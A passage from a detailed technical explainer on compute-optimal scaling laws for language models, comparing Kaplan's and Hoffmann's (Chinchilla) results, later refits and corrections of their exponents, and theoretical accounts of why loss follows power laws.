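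The gap between 40 billion and 67 billion parameters comes from a small difference in exponents, extrapolated to Gopher's budget, which was nearly 200 times the largest isoFLOP budget. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the lower figure to the Huber function, which gave less weight to the low-compute runs because those runs fitted the formula badly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later traced the lower figure to a search that had stopped too early, and their corrected fit agrees with the other two methods.

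The team also tested the new rule against Kaplan's at a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs. They calculated that the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule and 2.86 billion based on their own training curves. They then trained networks of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

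If N and D both grow as C^0.50, their ratio stays the same at every budget. The exponents alone do not say what that ratio is. It depends on the fitted constants, and it can be read from the projections that Hoffmann and colleagues published for models of different sizes. The training-curve method pairs 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens and 67 billion parameters with 1.5 trillion. Dividing tokens by parameters gives these ratios:

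| Parameters | Training curves | IsoFLOP curves | Three-term formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

"Twenty tokens per parameter" is rounded from the first column of ratios, and the isoFLOP method gives nearly the same figure for small models. For large models, even a slight difference between the two exponents makes the ratio move away from 20. The corrected three-term fit supports a constant ratio of 20, but the original fit did not.

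The rule makes the allocation problem easy to solve by hand. With D = 20N, the budget is C = 6N × 20N = 120N², so

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{120}} \qquad D = 20N$$

For GPT-3's compute budget, this gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, instead of the actual 175 billion and 300 billion. According to the paper's table, OpenAI would have needed about 12 times the compute and 3.7 trillion tokens for 175 billion parameters to be the best choice. The paper's main text gives 4.2 trillion tokens for the same model, so these projections are approximate.

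Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked whether the ratio depends on how one counts parameters. They found that the sizes listed in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2% from a standard calculation based on the listed architectures. They refitted the three-term formula with three versions of the parameter counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

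### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction at full scale, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They chose the top of their estimated range, 40 to 70 billion, partly because of how much data they had. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two models as equal in compute, although by the 6ND rule Chinchilla used about 17% more.

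Chinchilla did better on almost everything the team measured:

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag, everyday common sense | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

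On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA and on all but one of the common-sense tests both were tested on.

The difference in loss behind these scores was probably small. The published three-term formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a gap of about 0.06 nats before rounding. That gap would be hard to see on most scaling plots, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

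Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test documents. Hoffmann and colleagues urged caution about this result because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include the test documents. They gave more weight to MMLU, BIG-bench and question answering, where they thought such leakage was less of a concern.

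Chinchilla and Gopher also differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla used a slightly different tokenizer, a more precise stored copy of its parameters, and the AdamW optimiser instead of the older Adam. In a separate test on a 680-million-parameter network, the new optimiser and the more precise copy together gave a clearly lower loss than Gopher's setup. Some of Chinchilla's advantage must therefore have come from better training methods. The team did not train a 280-billion-parameter model with these methods, so the exact share is unknown. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs is less affected by this problem, but it used far less compute.

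Because Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, it also needs about a quarter of the compute to process or generate each token.

A compute-optimal model is the best for its compute budget, but a model trained with more compute can still outperform it. Soon after Chinchilla, Google released PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens. PaLM used about five times as much compute as Chinchilla and outperformed it on a range of tasks. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a summary on DeepMind's website, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) wrote that their methods predicted this result. They estimated that the same compute would have been better used to train a model with 140 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens.

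### Limits of the evidence

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none between those and their small experiments. Two runs can show that 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 280 billion, but not which size was best. A model with 40 billion or 100 billion parameters might have done as well as Chinchilla or better.

The power law may not hold exactly. When the team separately fitted the thirds of the lower edge with the least, middle and most compute, the three lines gave different optimal model sizes, and the best size seemed to grow more slowly as compute increased. The team left this curvature out of their projections and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large compute budgets. If so, the best number of tokens per parameter would rise with scale instead of staying near 20.

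All the runs behind the estimates used less than one pass over the data, so the rule of twenty tokens per parameter describes training on mostly fresh text. Chinchilla itself repeated some text, with 1.24 passes over its main collection of web pages and 3.4 over Wikipedia. By the training-curve projection, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, but the 2022 experiments did not measure how much a second or third pass over the same text would help.

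## Why did the two studies disagree?

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens (as rounded by Hoffmann and colleagues), while Hoffmann's team recommended about 3.2 times as many of each. The two rules hardly differ at small budgets. Kaplan's fitted constants and Hoffmann's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter both give a network of about 340 million parameters at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At Gopher's budget, which is about 40,000 times larger, Kaplan's rule gives about 800 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 69 billion.

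*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assumes Hoffmann's loss formula is true and calculates how much compute a well-split run would need to match a run split by Kaplan's rule. With the corrected constants for that formula, the well-split run would need about 15% of the compute used by a Kaplan-split run at Gopher's budget.

### The learning-rate schedule

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues measured the losses of shorter runs partway through a schedule planned for about 131 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still close to its peak, which made short runs look worse than they were.

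As a result, the best split at a small budget appears to have more tokens and a smaller network than it really does. If this distortion shrinks as budgets grow, the best network size appears to increase too quickly with budget, which is the error Hoffmann's team suspected. But they had shown only that an overlong schedule raises the loss, and the exponent would stay the same if the distortion changed the best size by the same factor at every budget.

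Kaplan's team had tested learning rate schedules and called the choice "mostly irrelevant". But they used a network of 3 million parameters and compared only losses at the end of training, so the test could not reveal a problem with losses measured partway through. They also noted as a caveat that short runs might do better with higher learning rates, which they had not tried.

### Reproducing the 2020 exponent and correcting it

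In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected its suspected faults one after another. They trained transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 902 million parameters, at budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The study took more than 900 runs. They trained on OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's collection of pages linked from Reddit, and on RefinedWeb, a much larger crawl of the web.

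The exponent they set out to reproduce was 0.88. That was Kaplan's measurement before the correction for batch size, which brought it down to the published 0.73. With Kaplan's batch size, schedule and way of counting parameters, Porian and colleagues came close to it:

| Setup | Exponent for parameters, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for parameters, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb | Best size at Chinchilla's budget, RefinedWeb |
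|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
| Optimiser tuned, learning rate constant after warmup | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Porian's smallest network is 96 numbers wide and has a vocabulary of 50,432, so its last layer has 4.8 million parameters, and the network multiplies by all of them for every token it reads. Kaplan's team left this compute out. They had reason to exclude the embedding table at the input, because their laws for fully trained networks were cleaner without it and looking up one row takes almost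 no compute. But their networks probably also used that table as the last layer, where it does take compute. Leaving out the last layer shrinks Porian's smallest network by 94% and the largest by only 8%.

The next fault was in the warmup, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At twenty tokens per parameter, any network with fewer than about 79 million parameters would finish training before the warmup ended. The best run at a small budget therefore used a smaller network and more tokens than it should have needed, so that training could continue past the warmup. Because the token count was already too high at small budgets, it rose little at larger ones, and nearly all the extra compute seemed best used on a larger network. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per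 parameter. The exact length matters little. In a separate test on a network of 108 million parameters, varying the warmup from a quarter of that length to eight times as long changed the loss by less than 0.02.

Then they tested Hoffmann's explanation. None of their compute-optimal runs went past 10 billion tokens, where a cosine schedule spread over 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so the rate had been effectively constant. They gave every run its own cosine schedule that ended when its budget ran out. This doubled the compute the experiment needed and lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

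The remaining difference was in the optimiser settings. With Kaplan's batches of 524,000 tokens, a small network on a small compute budget gets only a few hundred updates. Porian's team ran 642 small training runs to find good values for the batch size, the learning rate and β₂, an AdamW setting that controls how long the optimiser averages the squared gradients. Small batches need a longer average because their gradients are noisy. The team chose batches ranging from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest network to 1.3 million for the largest. For this last experiment they went back to a constant learning rate after warmup, and the exponent was still 0.50 on RefinedWeb and 0.52 on OpenWebText2.

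A carefully matched decay is therefore not needed to get Hoffmann's split, but it is still worth using because it lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets. Hoffmann's team were also closer to the truth than the contradiction suggests, since a learning-rate schedule includes the warmup. Porian's team considered and rejected that reading because the experiment Hoffmann's team cited as evidence varied only the decay.

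In another test, Porian's team kept the tuned optimiser but restored the long warmup and left out the last layer again. The exponent rose to 0.72, almost exactly Kaplan's published 0.73. Kaplan's correction for batch size evidently had much the same effect as tuning the optimiser. The remaining faults in the published rule were the missing last layer and the long warmup.

The team tuned each network at twenty tokens per parameter, which might favour Hoffmann's answer. They estimated that tuning separately for every ratio would move the exponent by less than 0.032, further away from Kaplan's. The small compute budgets are a more serious limitation. Chinchilla's budget was about 23,000 times the largest one in these experiments, so the prediction of 77 billion parameters is a long extrapolation, even though it is within 10% of Chinchilla's actual size.

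### Leaving out the embeddings

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula was right and asked what exponent someone would measure if they used small networks and left the embeddings out of the parameter count.

Let N′ be the number of parameters without embeddings and C′ = 6N′D the compute calculated from it. If networks keep the same ratio of width to depth, N′ grows as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. The total is then

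$$N = N' + \omega N'^{1/3}$$

with ω about 47,500 for the networks that Hoffmann's team listed. Substituting this into the three-term formula gives

$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N' + \omega N'^{1/3}\right)^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N'}{C'}\right)^{\beta}$$

Minimising the loss at fixed C′ leads to the same balance condition as before, except for one extra factor:

$$s\,\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad s = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}e$$

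Here e is the share of all parameters in the embeddings, and s is the percentage by which N grows when N′ grows by 1%. When e is close to 1, s is about 1/3, so increasing N′ by 10% increases the true size N by only about 3%.

The local exponent p′ is the slope of the best N′ against C′ on logarithmic axes. Pearce and Song's expression for it can take this form:

$$p' = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \alpha s - \dfrac{4e(1-e)}{9s}}$$

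When embeddings are negligible, e is 0 and s is 1, and the formula reduces to the familiar β/(α + β). When they dominate, the parameter penalty falls only a third as fast with N′, so N′ has to grow faster to keep the two penalties in balance. Between these extremes the last term in the denominator pushes the exponent higher still, because the embedding share shrinks as the network grows and each addition to N′ does more good than the one before. With the corrected constants α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the formula gives:

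| Parameters without embeddings (N′) | Embedding share of the total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

The relationship is not a power law, even though it comes from the same formula that gives a nearly equal split. A single straight line fitted across Kaplan's range has an intermediate slope. Pearce and Song simulated 20 networks ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, and got a fitted exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants.

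The same approach nearly explains why the studies differ on how fast loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan's exponent was 0.057 before the batch-size correction, while Hoffmann's formula implies 0.155 to 0.178 for the loss above the floor. Fitting a curve with no floor to simulated data without embeddings gave 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's value.

The smallest simulated network has about 0.44 million parameters, including embeddings. That is a hundredth the size of the smallest network Hoffmann's team listed, so the simulation applies Hoffmann's formula well outside the range of its data. Pearce and Song also trained five real networks with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

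Barkeshli and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers with only two layers. When they counted embeddings, the exponents for parameters and tokens were nearly equal. When they left embeddings out, the exponent for parameters was 0.742, even though they had not changed the learning-rate schedule. These fits are rough, because the exponent for tokens was 0.386 and the two should add up to 1 if compute is 6ND.

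Pearce and Song's experiments with small networks also provide evidence about the learning-rate schedule. Choosing the best learning rate for each network size, instead of one rate for all, lowered the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49. Switching from one cosine curve per size, as in Kaplan's study, to several of different lengths, as in Hoffmann's, raised it from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation predicts that this switch would lower it.

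### How far the two explanations agree

Both papers add back the same missing number, width times vocabulary size, which is the size of both the embedding table and the last layer. Pearce and Song count it because they think embeddings add to what a network can learn, while Porian and colleagues count it because the last layer uses compute. The correction is the same if one table serves as both the embedding table and the last layer.

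They differ on how much the omission explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it accounts for more than the whole gap between 0.51 and Kaplan's 0.73. In Porian's experiments, counting the last layer lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, and shortening the warmup lowered it by about another 0.10. Each amount could change if the corrections were made in a different order. Porian's experiments deserve more weight here because they used about as much compute as Kaplan's, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's. Most likely, the omission was the largest single cause and the warmup explains most of the rest.

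The data from Kaplan's 2020 runs are not public, so nobody outside his team can check this against them. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses 238 measurements from Porian's Kaplan-style runs.

The agreement Henighan and colleagues found for images and video now looks less reassuring too. According to Porian and colleagues, that study undercounted compute in the same way and used the same long warmup.

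### Small errors and long extrapolations

All of these faults matter less as networks grow, so they changed the exponent and not only the constant in front. The last layer becomes a small part of the total, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimiser's settings.

Suppose two fits agree at a budget C₀ and their exponents differ by Δ. At a larger budget C, their recommended sizes differ by a factor of

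$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\Delta}$$

If two fitted exponents differ by 0.05, their predictions of the best model size differ by a factor of 1.4 after a thousandfold extrapolation in compute. With a difference of 0.23, the gap between Kaplan's exponent and Hoffmann's, the factor is 4.9, and it rises to 24 after a millionfold extrapolation. Porian's RefinedWeb fits differ little within the range of the experiments. At the largest budget tested, the uncorrected line gives a best size of roughly 700 million parameters and the fully corrected line about 500 million, but at Chinchilla's budget they give 3 trillion and 77 billion.

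The problems did not show in the quality of the fit. The uncorrected line explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size on RefinedWeb, slightly more than the corrected line did. The curve of lowest loss against compute also looked right, because undercounting compute almost exactly offset the higher losses caused by the long warmup and large batches.

Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters and all compute, and including a floor when fitting loss against compute. Porian and colleagues suggest also checking whether the lowest loss at each compute budget follows a curve that predicts the loss of larger runs. Only their tuned runs passed this check. They trained a 902-million-parameter network with about three times their largest earlier budget, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend.

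Even a well-run study measures the best split only for the training method it uses. In preliminary experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues used maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as networks get wider. They found exponents of about 0.42 for parameters and 0.58 for tokens, so the best number of tokens per parameter would rise with compute.

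## How precisely do the fits fix the best split?

Hoffmann's three-term formula is the most widely useful of the three methods because it predicts the loss for any number of parameters and tokens, not just the best pair. But for Gopher's compute budget, it gave a much smaller optimal model than the other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to check the formula without access to the original data.

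### Reading the data off a figure

The 2022 paper has a scatter plot with a dot for each training run. The dot's position gives parameters and compute, and its colour gives the final loss. Besiroglu's team saved the plot as a vector graphic, which stores the exact position and colour of every dot as text. They matched positions to the axis labels and colours to the colour scale, and recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs. The scale has only 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats.

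They set aside five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses. To the other 240 they fitted the same formula by the same method:

$$L = 1.8172 + 482.01\,N^{-0.3478} + 2085.43\,D^{-0.3658}$$

This fits the recovered runs much better than the published version, for two reasons.

The first is rounding. The paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. For a run on 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the data penalty 13% too large. Restoring the missing digits closes most of the gap in fit, though the refit remains clearly better.

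The second is a search that stopped too early. Hoffmann's program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't change which constants fit best, but it makes every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the search ended before it reached them. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this.

The same fault explains why the published uncertainty was so small. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random samples of their data and reported that the exponent for parameters lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Each refit had also stopped early, close to where it started, so they all gave nearly the same result. Besiroglu's team ran 4,000 such refits to completion and found an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times the published width. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one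 would have required about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the 240 they had.

### Three answers for Gopher's budget

Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². With the refitted constants, the solution for the best split gives

$$G = \left(\frac{0.3478 \times 482.01}{0.3658 \times 2085.43}\right)^{1/0.7136} \approx 0.120 \qquad N_{\text{opt}} = G\,(9.6\times10^{22})^{0.5126} \approx 7.2\times10^{10}$$

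The same calculation with each set of constants gives:

| Constants | E | α | β | Best size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, as printed | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, all digits | 1.6934 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The printed constants give a model smaller than the 40 billion parameters the paper reports. The refit agrees with the other two methods and with Chinchilla's actual size.

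The refit also changes how much there is left to gain from scale. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 nats above the floor by the printed constants, but only 0.16 by the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that relied on the old constants and may need revising, including Epoch AI's own estimate of the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

### How much the answer can move

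In the refit, the exponent for parameters has a standard error of about 0.02, and this uncertainty matters more as compute budgets grow. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, Besiroglu's team found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which means the best model size could be anywhere from about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

The choice of runs also matters, since 2% of them can change the best model size by a factor of 1.7. When the team put the five unusual runs back, β rose from 0.366 to 0.452. They write that their main conclusions hold, and their appendix gives an exponent of 0.512 for parameters, but the values of α and β listed beside it give 0.567. With those constants, the best model for Gopher's budget has about 123 billion parameters and six tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues got similar exponents, 0.56 to 0.57, from 217 of the recovered runs,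 all below 10²¹ FLOPs.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked at another possible source of error, the parameter counts. The 2022 paper lists 50 models, and every listed size was larger than the one they calculated from the architecture, by 7.4% on average. Counting five blocks of attention parameters per layer, instead of the usual four, reproduced 44 of the 50 listed sizes. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used, and fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

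They then distorted the counts on purpose in four ways and refitted the formula each time:

- **Multiplying every count by the same factor** changed A but left α almost the same. The best ratio moved to a new level and stayed flat. By the formula, doubling every count would roughly halve the ratio.
- **Adding the same number to every count** changed the trend. As the added number went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. With β near 0.37, the exponent for the best size would fall from about 0.65 to 0.43.
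- **Stretching or squeezing the range of sizes** also changed the trend. If large models look larger than they are and small ones smaller, α comes out too low, and the best number of tokens per parameter appears to fall with scale.
- **Adding random noise** raised the estimated ratio and, at high levels, made the uncertainty about ten times larger.

Subtracting a constant is close to what Kaplan's team did when they left out the embeddings, and it shifts the exponent in the same direction. Schaeffer's team concluded that developers can still rely on the 2022 rule. Their tests support this with respect to parameter counts. But every refit used the same recovered runs and the same formula, so the tests could not reveal a problem with either.

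### The flat bottom of the valley

A wide range of best sizes would matter more if the loss rose steeply on either side of the optimum. It does not. Suppose that a model is r times too large or too small for its budget C, and let C′ be the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best split. At the optimum, small changes in the two penalties cancel, so only a squared term remains:

$$\ln\frac{C}{C'} \approx \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,(\ln r)^2$$

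The budget itself does not appear on the right-hand side, so a given mistake in size wastes the same share of compute at any scale. The full refitted formula gives these costs at Gopher's budget:

| Error in model size | Extra loss (nats) | Share of compute wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.002 | 6% |
| 2 times | 0.005 | 16% |
| 4 times | 0.020 | 48% |
| 10 times | 0.056 | 82% |

Missing the best model size by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.005 nats, a quarter of the difference that Kaplan's team saw between repeated runs of the same network. The optimum is therefore hard to find, but a moderate miss does little harm. Even using the 32 billion parameters that the printed constants give would raise the loss by only 0.007 nats, although that is equivalent to wasting a fifth of the compute.

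If the true optimum at 10²⁶ FLOPs is between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter, a developer who aimed for the middle of that range would waste at most about 11% of the compute budget, though 11% is still 19 times the compute used for Gopher.

### Errors from the method of fitting

Czech and colleagues used the same measure of wasted compute to estimate the cost of errors from fitting parabolas to isoFLOP curves. They recovered the points from the published curves for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of models, and extrapolated to the budget of its largest model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The optimal number of tokens from the parabolas was about 60% higher than from a direct fit of the three-term formula. If the direct fit is right, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

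For the recovered Chinchilla data, the waste at Gopher's budget was 37.9%. Removing points far from the centre of a curve and curves too shallow to have a clear minimum reduced it to 12.5%. These figures probably overstate the error in the 2022 paper, whose own parabolas gave 63 billion parameters. According to Besiroglu's refit, that choice would waste less than 1%.

Many researchers prefer parabolas because fitting all five constants at once has a reputation for being unreliable. Very different values of A and B fit almost equally well, so a search can stop long before it finds the best ones. Czech and colleagues avoid this by searching only over α and β. With those fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values directly. In simulations designed to suit parabolas, with equal exponents and perfectly centred curves, the parabola method still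 had about eight times the variance of a direct fit.

The three-term formula may itself be wrong. Barkeshli and colleagues found that it often fits much worse than a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D, and they suggest abandoning it. *Skaling* keeps the same ingredients but adds an exponent γ that lets the two penalties interact:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

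With γ = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On an L-shaped set of training runs, the new version cut the error of distant extrapolations to about a sixth. On the full set, it fitted better within the range of the data but was only slightly better far outside it. The formula for the best split is unchanged, because the loss is lowest where the sum in brackets is lowest, so the recommended split changes only if the fitted values of α, β, A and B change.

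Curves that fit the same training runs well can still give very different forecasts. *Ambiguous Fits* took four sets of real training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard search returned. The study extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, at 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the dataset, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

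Some of that spread comes from poor searches, since the standard search ended with an error 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. The study averages errors over runs, as Hoffmann's team did, so some of its searches may have stopped early for the same reason. But on an artificial dataset, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. The study holds the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, so these factors describe uncertainty about future loss and don't directly measure uncertainty about the split.

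Forecasts over this distance can succeed. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a description of a set of openly released models, the Marin team registered a loss forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens before training it. They based the forecast on runs that each used at most 1/300 of the model's compute, and it was within 0.2% of the final loss. For a loss of about 2 nats, that is an error of 0.004 nats. This result is encouraging, but we can't estimate how often such forecasts fail from one success.

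### What loss leaves out

The split that minimizes loss may not be the best one for what a developer wants the model to do. Some properties hardly change with loss. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 25,000 passages generated by Chinchilla with passages from Gopher. Chinchilla had the lower loss, but the average toxicity scores were almost the same, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

Problem-solving does improve with scale, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a law to it directly. They measured the pass rate, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems:

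$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = F_k + \frac{A_k}{N^{\alpha_k}} + \frac{B_k}{D^{\beta_k}}$$

F_k is a floor like the one for loss, and every constant depends on k, the number of attempts. Since α_k and β_k can change with k, the best split could also depend on k, and it may differ from the best split for loss. The team tested Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on 128 grade-school and 128 competition mathematics problems.

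The fitted floors do not predict what larger models can do. For one attempt at the grade-school problems, the floor F_k was 3.87, which would cap the pass rate at 2% at any model size. A version of the law based on compute alone had a floor of about 2, which would cap the rate at about 14%. Later language models have far exceeded both caps.

Forecasts for the Pythia model trained with the most compute became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 to 300 of that compute. The probability that a model assigned to a correct written solution was a steadier guide. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the constants linking this probability to the pass rate barely changed, even when they fitted them to models with a 100,000th of the compute. Loss on text that resembles the task may therefore be more informative than average loss on all text.

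Their estimates of how pass rates depend on N and D are weaker because they used checkpoints saved partway through training instead of finished models. They did this to cover more combinations of N and D, but Hoffmann's team criticised the same practice in Kaplan's study.

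## Why should loss follow a power law, and does theory predict an equal split?

The compute-optimal N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so parameters and tokens grow equally only if the parameter exponent α equals the data exponent β. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the near-equality of α and β is an empirical finding. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives the split for any loss of this form, but takes the exponents as given. A theory of the equal split has to explain why loss follows a power law in each resource and why the two exponents match.

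### Cells on a data manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as approximating a curved surface with flat pieces. Suppose that a network reduces its inputs to points on a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and divides it into cells of width s. The number of cells is proportional to N, so N ∝ s^(−d). A linear approximation inside a cell is off by an amount proportional to s², and both squared error and cross-entropy above its floor grow as the square of that:

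$$L - E \;\propto\; s^4 \;\propto\; N^{-4/d}$$

In ten dimensions, halving the width of the cells requires 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as many parameters and divides the excess loss by 16, so the excess loss falls as a power of the parameter count with an exponent of 0.4.

To test this, they trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activations, and the estimates were close to 4/α. A simple image classifier also fitted this relation well.

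Language did not fit the relation α = 4/d. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2. This doesn't contradict the theory, which requires only that α be at least 4/d because data with a simple structure can be easier to learn. But Kaplan's exponent came from a fit without a floor on the loss. The refitted Hoffmann exponent of 0.348 implies only 11 or 12 dimensions, which makes the mismatch much larger. Sharma and Kaplan's method of measuring d is also less reliable above about 20 dimensions.

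Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same reasoning to data. With D examples scattered over the manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss again falls with an exponent of about 4/d. Then α = β, and the best split is equal. In linear models, they also found that exchanging random features for random training examples turns the formula for how loss depends on parameters into the formula for how it depends on data.

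Each of these laws assumes that the other resource is unlimited, a case Bahri and colleagues call resolution-limited scaling. If the abundant resource grows instead, the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1 in the amount of data or the width of the network, whatever the data are. They call this variance-limited scaling, because the remaining error comes from chance variation in the training sample or the initial weights. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that both kinds of scaling occur together in linear models, where the loss follows the resolution-limited exponent in the scarce resource and the variance-limited exponent in the abundant one.

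The equality of α and β therefore applies at two extremes, whereas a compute-optimal run is limited by both parameters and data. It also applies to networks trained until they fit their examples, but Hoffmann's runs made less than one pass over the text. Outside language, the measured exponents can differ widely. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data in models of molecules. With those exponents, N should grow only as C^0.35, so most of any extra compute should go into data.

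### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the idea that a network learns separate skills or facts, which it either has or lacks. Predicting the next number in a sequence is one example. They assume that networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and that the k-th most common skill is needed on a fraction of tokens

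$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose that each missing skill costs the same extra loss whenever it is needed. After the network has learned n skills, the excess loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

$$L - E \;\propto\; \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

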